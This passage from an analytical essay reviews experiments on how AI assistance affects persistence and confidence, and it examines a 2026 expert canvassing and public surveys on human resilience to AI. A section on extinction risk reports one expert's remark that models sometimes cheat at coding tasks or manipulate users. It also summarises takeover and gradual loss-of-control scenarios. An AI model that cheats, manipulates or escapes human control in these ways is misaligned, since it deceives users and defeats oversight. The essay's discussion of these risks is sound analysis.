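A few respondents doubted that human traits would change much in ten years. Marjory Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation thought it would be "hubris" to claim that core traits would have changed by then. Larry Lannom of the Corporation for National Research Initiatives expected AI to be extremely disruptive, but to alter those traits no more than the industrial revolution had. They may well be right about basic capacities, but several items on the list concern habits and attitudes, such as willingness to think deeply and confidence in one's own abilities, which can change much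 faster.

### What experiments have found

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of these worries, a set of three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant and the other group did them alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

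That result probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. Someone weak at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying answers from the AI. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

In the second experiment, everyone first took a skill test without AI, and exclusions were based on that test. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. The AI group again skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions, and its 168 analysed participants showed larger gaps. The AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the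 others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so this is not the slow decline that Markham described. It is more likely that the people working alone got more practice, which is closer to Ess's no-skilling. The higher skip rates, where they hold up, suggest that people also became less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues think that quick answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working alone feels harder afterwards. Annoyance at losing a useful assistant could have a similar effect. The comparison group in the second and third experiments also lost a sidebar, but it held only old solutions or general tips, so losing it was unlikely to annoy them much.

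How people used the assistant seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. But participants chose how to use it, and people who ask for answers may be less motivated to begin with. The groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems.

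A separate experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, avoids this problem by assigning people a way of using AI, although it measured how they felt, not how well they performed. Tkacik (2026) describes the experiment in a Penn State University article, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Yidan Yin and three colleagues recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management for two writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, some wrote by hand, some worked on their ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted the AI's output. Everyone did the second task without AI.

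After the first task, people who had copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the work than those who wrote it themselves. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such a task without AI, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. People who had collaborated with AI did not differ meaningfully from those who had worked without it. The drops in confidence and meaning remained after the second task.

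This gives limited support to Ricart's point about confidence. Unsurprisingly, people feel little ownership of text they were told to copy. The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether the losses last until the next day, although Tkacik reports that they "cannot be easily undone". Liu and colleagues also tested people straight after taking the AI away, and they say they don't know how long the effects last.

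People might keep copying anyway partly because of how it feels. The copiers enjoyed the first task more than people who wrote by hand and were more satisfied with the outcome, by up to 29%. When they had to write for themselves, their satisfaction fell to 21% below that of people who had done so all along. Someone judging by how the work feels would conclude that the AI was helping and would be reluctant to go back to writing without it.

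Both experiments partly support the hopeful respondents, since neither found clear harm to people who used AI as a partner or a source of hints. But Poldrack and Uuk had predicted that most people would choose the easier way to use AI, and when Liu and colleagues let participants use the assistant however they liked, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers. Those participants had little reason to do otherwise, though, because their pay did not depend on getting the problems right and they did not know when they would lose access to the assistant. A student preparing for an exam that doesn't allow AI might use it quite differently.

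## The 2026 canvassing on adapting to AI

The 2022 and 2025 canvassings were about what AI would do to people's control and abilities. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), Anderson and Rainie turned to how well people would adjust to AI, which they call resilience. They emailed more than 4,000 people, about twice as many as the year before, and 386 replied between December 26, 2025 and February 12, 2026. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, about 330 to 360 people answered each multiple-choice question, and 249 wrote at least a sentence or two.

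Of the respondents, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this in ten to twenty years. The remaining questions were about whichever period each person had chosen. By then, 56% expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions, while 24% said about half and 18% said less. About a third (31%) expected most people to feel more satisfaction than dissatisfaction about this, 32% expected the reverse, and 33% expected equal amounts. Just over half (53%) expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient, though only 10% chose "very", and 45% expected them to be a little resilient or not at all.

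Anderson and Rainie present these results more gloomily in their executive summary. Under the label "Resilience worries", they lead with the 45% and describe the 53% only as "about half". They also write that the "vast majority" of respondents wanted a coordinated resilience infrastructure. None of the published multiple-choice questions covered this, so the claim must rest on the written answers. But only 249 of the 386 respondents (65%) wrote answers, and some of them rejected the idea.

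### Why institutions should act first

The main proposal Anderson and Rainie draw from the essays is an "institutions-first" agenda, on the reasoning that adapting cannot protect people from decisions others make about them. Maha Jouini of the African Union Development Agency gave the example of a cancer survivor who applies for a job. Screening software treats the gap in her employment as a productivity risk, so she gets no interview, and no person looks at her file. Being resilient does not help her, because she does not know what happened and has nobody to appeal to.

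Fernando Barrio, who teaches business and law at Queen Mary University of London, wrote that AI takes disagreements that people once had in the open and moves them into opaque systems where nobody is clearly responsible. He expected countries with weak institutions to fare worst, because they import these systems and find them hard to refuse. Rita McGrath of Columbia Business School pointed out that companies can use AI to estimate how desperate a customer is and set the price accordingly, a price the customer cannot lower by coping well.

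The argument also applies to products that people choose for themselves. Stefaan Verhulst of New York University's GovLab thought it unfair to tell people to limit their use of technologies that companies design to be hard to resist. Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University said that each user gets the benefits of AI directly, while harms such as declining trust are spread across society. If so, individual users have little reason to limit their use.

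Anderson and Rainie compiled a list of duties from the essays, without saying how many people supported each one. They include:

- **Governments** should ban some uses of AI, require independent safety audits before release, give people a way to contest automated decisions, and change taxes that encourage companies to replace workers.
- **AI developers** should submit to those audits, build in pauses that make human overseers think, and present outputs as probable instead of certain.
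- **Employers** should use AI to support workers more than to replace them, and keep some areas of work free of it.
- **Schools** should teach "existential literacy", the Italian philosopher Andrea Lavazza's term for understanding how technologies change people's goals, values and identities.

Marc Rotenberg, who had predicted in 2022 that governments would pass binding laws on AI, was now more concerned about enforcement. He told Anderson and Rainie that many governments had adopted AI strategies or rules while giving regulators too little money, too few audit powers and weak penalties. He also thought a right to an explanation was not enough, because a rejected loan applicant who learns the reason still needs a human to talk to and a way to get the decision changed.

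On audits, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland wrote that AI companies were testing their own systems and rarely gave outsiders enough access to repeat the tests. He argued that nobody would accept this from a drug company. The proposals for schools are less developed, but the AI researcher Helen Edwards made the concrete suggestion of letting students struggle with a problem before offering them AI.

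Some essayists doubted that institutions would do any of this. Kevin Leicht, a sociologist at the University of Illinois, predicted that the United States would not encourage competition or enforce ethical standards: "We simply will not do it." Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics wrote that schools, health services and other public bodies are so short of money that they adopt AI without checking it properly. If she is right, some of the institutions that are supposed to protect people are helping to create the problem, and individuals who need help are less likely to get it.

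Mike Linksvayer, head of developer policy at the code-sharing platform GitHub, agreed that institutions matter most but saw no need for a special programme. He told Anderson and Rainie that the best policies for a world with AI are mostly ones that were good before it, such as broad access to education and governments that spread power widely. His argument is persuasive for education and taxes, but less so for safety audits and the right to contest an automated decision, which have little purpose without automated systems.

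### Judgment and habits

Other essayists put more weight on what people do themselves. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation and management at the University of Southern Denmark, described "cognitive triage", in which people with too much to think through narrow their attention, go along with things and stop thinking about some of them. He suspected that this is the most common way of coping with overwhelming change, and said it works "disturbingly well".

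AI makes triage much easier. Rehn described an employee who lets AI write an email, then a report, then the reasons for a decision, until the job consists of clicking "approve" on the output of systems the employee no longer understands. He thought that some triage was necessary, but that people needed judgment to recognise when it had become surrender. To help people keep that judgment, he recommended deliberate pauses before accepting AI's output, and "craft zones" where people work without automation to keep their skills.

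Angela Butts Chester, a pastoral counsellor, wrote that the outcome would depend less on the technology than on "the capacities humans choose to cultivate". Arlindo Oliveira, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Lisbon, wanted people to learn when to rely on AI, when to override it and when not to use it. The experiments with fractions and writing tasks suggest that how someone uses AI can make a large difference. Such advice is sensible for tools that people operate themselves, but it would not have helped Jouini's job applicant, who did not use the screening software.

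Even with chatbots, expecting people to keep good habits may be unrealistic. Mel Sellick, a psychologist who studies how people interact with AI, criticised "the myth of the reasonable user", the assumption that people are always attentive, rational and hard to manipulate. She was writing about the designers of AI systems, but advice to pause and check every answer depends on much the same assumption.

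Rehn also supported the institutional agenda. He wanted regulators, unions, auditors and a way for people harmed by a decision to find out who answers for it. People need both their own judgment and institutional protection, because they won't use a right of appeal if they never doubt the decision, and they can do little about their doubts without one.

His essay also makes the 53% harder to interpret. He wrote that the employee who approves everything "will look resilient, because the outputs keep flowing", and respondents might disagree about whether this person had adjusted well. Evelyne Tauchnitz of the University of Lucerne wanted to define individual resilience as the ability to judge, dissent and act even when adapting would be easier. By that definition, passive acceptance is a failure. Anderson and Rainie report that many essayists expected a large share of people, perhaps most,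 to accept AI's influence passively, so some who predicted resilience may have been pessimistic about human agency.

### From gradual surrender to extinction

An anonymous computer scientist at a major American university predicted that as AI becomes better than humans in one area after another, people will trust it more than they trust each other in those areas. Each person will keep making the short-sighted choice to rely on it, and this "may eventually end badly for humankind". People could lose control this way without anyone seizing power or deciding to give it up. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* describes a similar drift, in which people find it harder and harder to question or even notice what has changed.

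Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, expected nearly the opposite. She told Anderson and Rainie that people shape AI through the data they select, the goals they set and the rules they make. The printing press, electricity, cars and the internet all caused alarm and some real harm, and societies responded with regulation, safety standards and new skills. She expected AI to give many more people access to expertise that used to be scarce. She thought that AI, used well, would increase human agency if people learned to verify its output and demand human review of important decisions.

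Her historical examples are good evidence that societies can adapt to disruptive tools, but weaker evidence about systems that can act on their own. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, made this point about nuclear power. He thought it was much easier to govern than highly capable AI because uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code.

Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them want. He expected that within ten years AI would probably outperform any human at most economically and strategically important tasks. He wrote that alignment methods work most of the time, but that models sometimes cheat at programming tasks or manipulate users. A small failure rate is tolerable in a coding assistant, but he was thinking of AI that runs farms,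 factories and armies. He described three ways this could go wrong: a sudden takeover, a loss of control too gradual for people to notice, and a world where some governments control their own AI but cannot protect people from everyone else's. He thought any of these could lead to human extinction. Until alignment improves, he favoured international limits on AI that can outthink people.

David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that the canvassing's questions assumed humans would continue to exist. He thought extinction could be more likely than not and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Mikhail Samin of the AI Governance and Safety Institute expected "that people stop existing", because nobody knows how to keep sufficiently powerful systems from pursuing goals outside human control. Noetel put the chance of everyone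 dying by the end of the century at 1% to 20% if appropriate action isn't taken.

Krueger told Anderson and Rainie that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". If the risk is anywhere near his estimate, reducing it should come first. But the other efforts would still matter if humanity survives, and some of them, such as independent safety tests, could also lower the risk of extinction. Krueger's complaint about the questionnaire is fair, because someone who expects human extinction can't sensibly say how satisfied most people will be.

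### How the questions shaped the answers

The phrase "influence, guide or control" combines three different things. A weather app influences whether someone takes an umbrella, a navigation app guides a driver, and a bank's software can control who gets a loan. A respondent who expected AI to influence nearly everything without controlling any of it would still have had to choose "nearly all".

Two of the essays show how much depends on the wording. Sellick thought AI already affected every part of life, since even people who avoid it read emails that colleagues wrote with its help. Linksvayer expected it to influence only a minority of most people's daily decisions over the next ten years, usually indirectly. They may disagree more about what counts as influence than about the future. The 56% is therefore a poor measure of how many respondents expected AI to be in control, and its match with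 the 56% from 2022 is a coincidence.

The essay prompt had a similar effect. It asked respondents who doubted that AI would play a much larger role only to explain why. It asked everyone else which capacities people "must" cultivate and what actions "must we take right now", which assumed that something needed to be done. The version of the question published in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays* leaves out the part for doubters and states that AI's role is likely to grow.

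Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, objected to the word "resilience". He told Anderson and Rainie that if people must be resilient to AI as though it were a force of nature, then "no one is really responsible for it and no one can really stop it". Jutla also called LLMs "crude algorithms", which is hard to reconcile with what current models can do, but his point about responsibility does not depend on the models being weak.

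The essayists were asked for actions, so they proposed many. The prompt also listed "cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities", and several essayists, including Rehn and Barrio, addressed these four in order. The essayists' preference for institutions is more informative, because they were asked about both individuals and societies and were not told which should act first.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center describes three multiple-choice questions about the future but published answers to four. It did not publish answers to another, which asked what share of digitally connected people would master each of eight "dimensions" of resilience. Three of the dimensions were closely related to control and thinking: developing one's own thinking alongside AI, keeping independent judgment about information, and protecting one's attention and autonomy.

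Anderson and Rainie say they omitted the answers because the essays covered the open question broadly and did not address these dimensions. That would be a good reason not to organise the essays around the dimensions, but it is a weak one for withholding the percentages, which do not depend on the essays. Linksvayer offered a better reason by asking what baseline and government policies respondents were supposed to assume when estimating how many people would master each dimension. Still, the organisers could have published the results with that warning. They did publish the wording of the questions, because respondents might have had it in mind as they wrote.

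Some of the agreement between the essays may also have come from LLMs, if many writers asked similar models for ideas. Of the writers who answered the question about LLMs, 26% had used one: 19% somewhat, and 7% enough to make a significant difference. About 50 others did not answer. The question had no option for an essay that an LLM had mostly written, and its strongest option described the model as "enhancing my honest, personal response", so the answers probably understate heavy use.

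Anderson and Rainie's own use of LLMs to look for themes is less of a concern, because readers can check the themes against the essays and, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the two made all the choices themselves. But the report does not give the number of essays that support each theme, so it is hard to tell a common view from a striking one that a model or an editor picked out.

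### What the American public thinks

The Elon center asked the American public related questions from May 14 to 18, 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,505 adults, including 1,163 LLM users. Its page footers call it a survey of "U.S. adult LLM users", but they must be wrong, because the report estimates that 65% of American adults had used an LLM in the past week, which a survey of users alone could not show. The figures below on purpose and critical thinking therefore describe all adults, while those on dependence and personal benefits describe users.

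When asked to choose between two statements, 64% of adults agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% agreed that it will help them find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. The choice was not quite even, because being replaced in most tasks is a bigger change than being freed from routine ones. Fifty-five percent were not confident that people will keep the ability to think critically and evaluate information, and 15% were confident. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), a web summary, merges these results, reporting that nearly two-thirds of adults expect AI to seriously diminish "purpose, agency and thinking", although the 64% figure was only about purpose and meaning.

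LLM users were much more positive about the effects on themselves. Rainie and Anderson found that 42% of users thought AI had improved their critical thinking, while 8% thought it had worsened it. For decision-making the figures were 39% and 6%, and for motivation to learn new skills they were 52% and 5%. Yet 39% said they were growing too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% said they felt lazy at least sometimes when using them.

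If the same users answered both questions, at least 31% felt overly dependent but did not say their critical thinking had got worse. Some may think better with an LLM and worry about managing without it. Others may not have noticed a decline, since people can misjudge their own abilities. Similar misjudgment could explain the gap between people's fears for others and their satisfaction with themselves, although the question about others was also about the future.

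The public and the essayists disagree about which institutions can help. Rainie and Anderson report that 39% of adults thought the companies making AI tools could be extremely or very effective at helping people adapt, compared with 34% for colleges and universities and 27% for employers. Confidence in government and the legal system was significantly lower. The essayists gave governments many of the most important duties and wanted tighter rules for the companies.

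A separate survey on jobs had similar results. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, published in October 2026, found that 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 52% agreed that its effects would leave most workers with little control over their futures. Sixty percent agreed that workers must adapt on their own rather than expect outside help, although some of them may have thought that workers needed help but wouldn't get it. The survey also found that 59% of adults wanted the wealth that AI generates to be widely shared, which would be hard to arrange without government, but only 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs.
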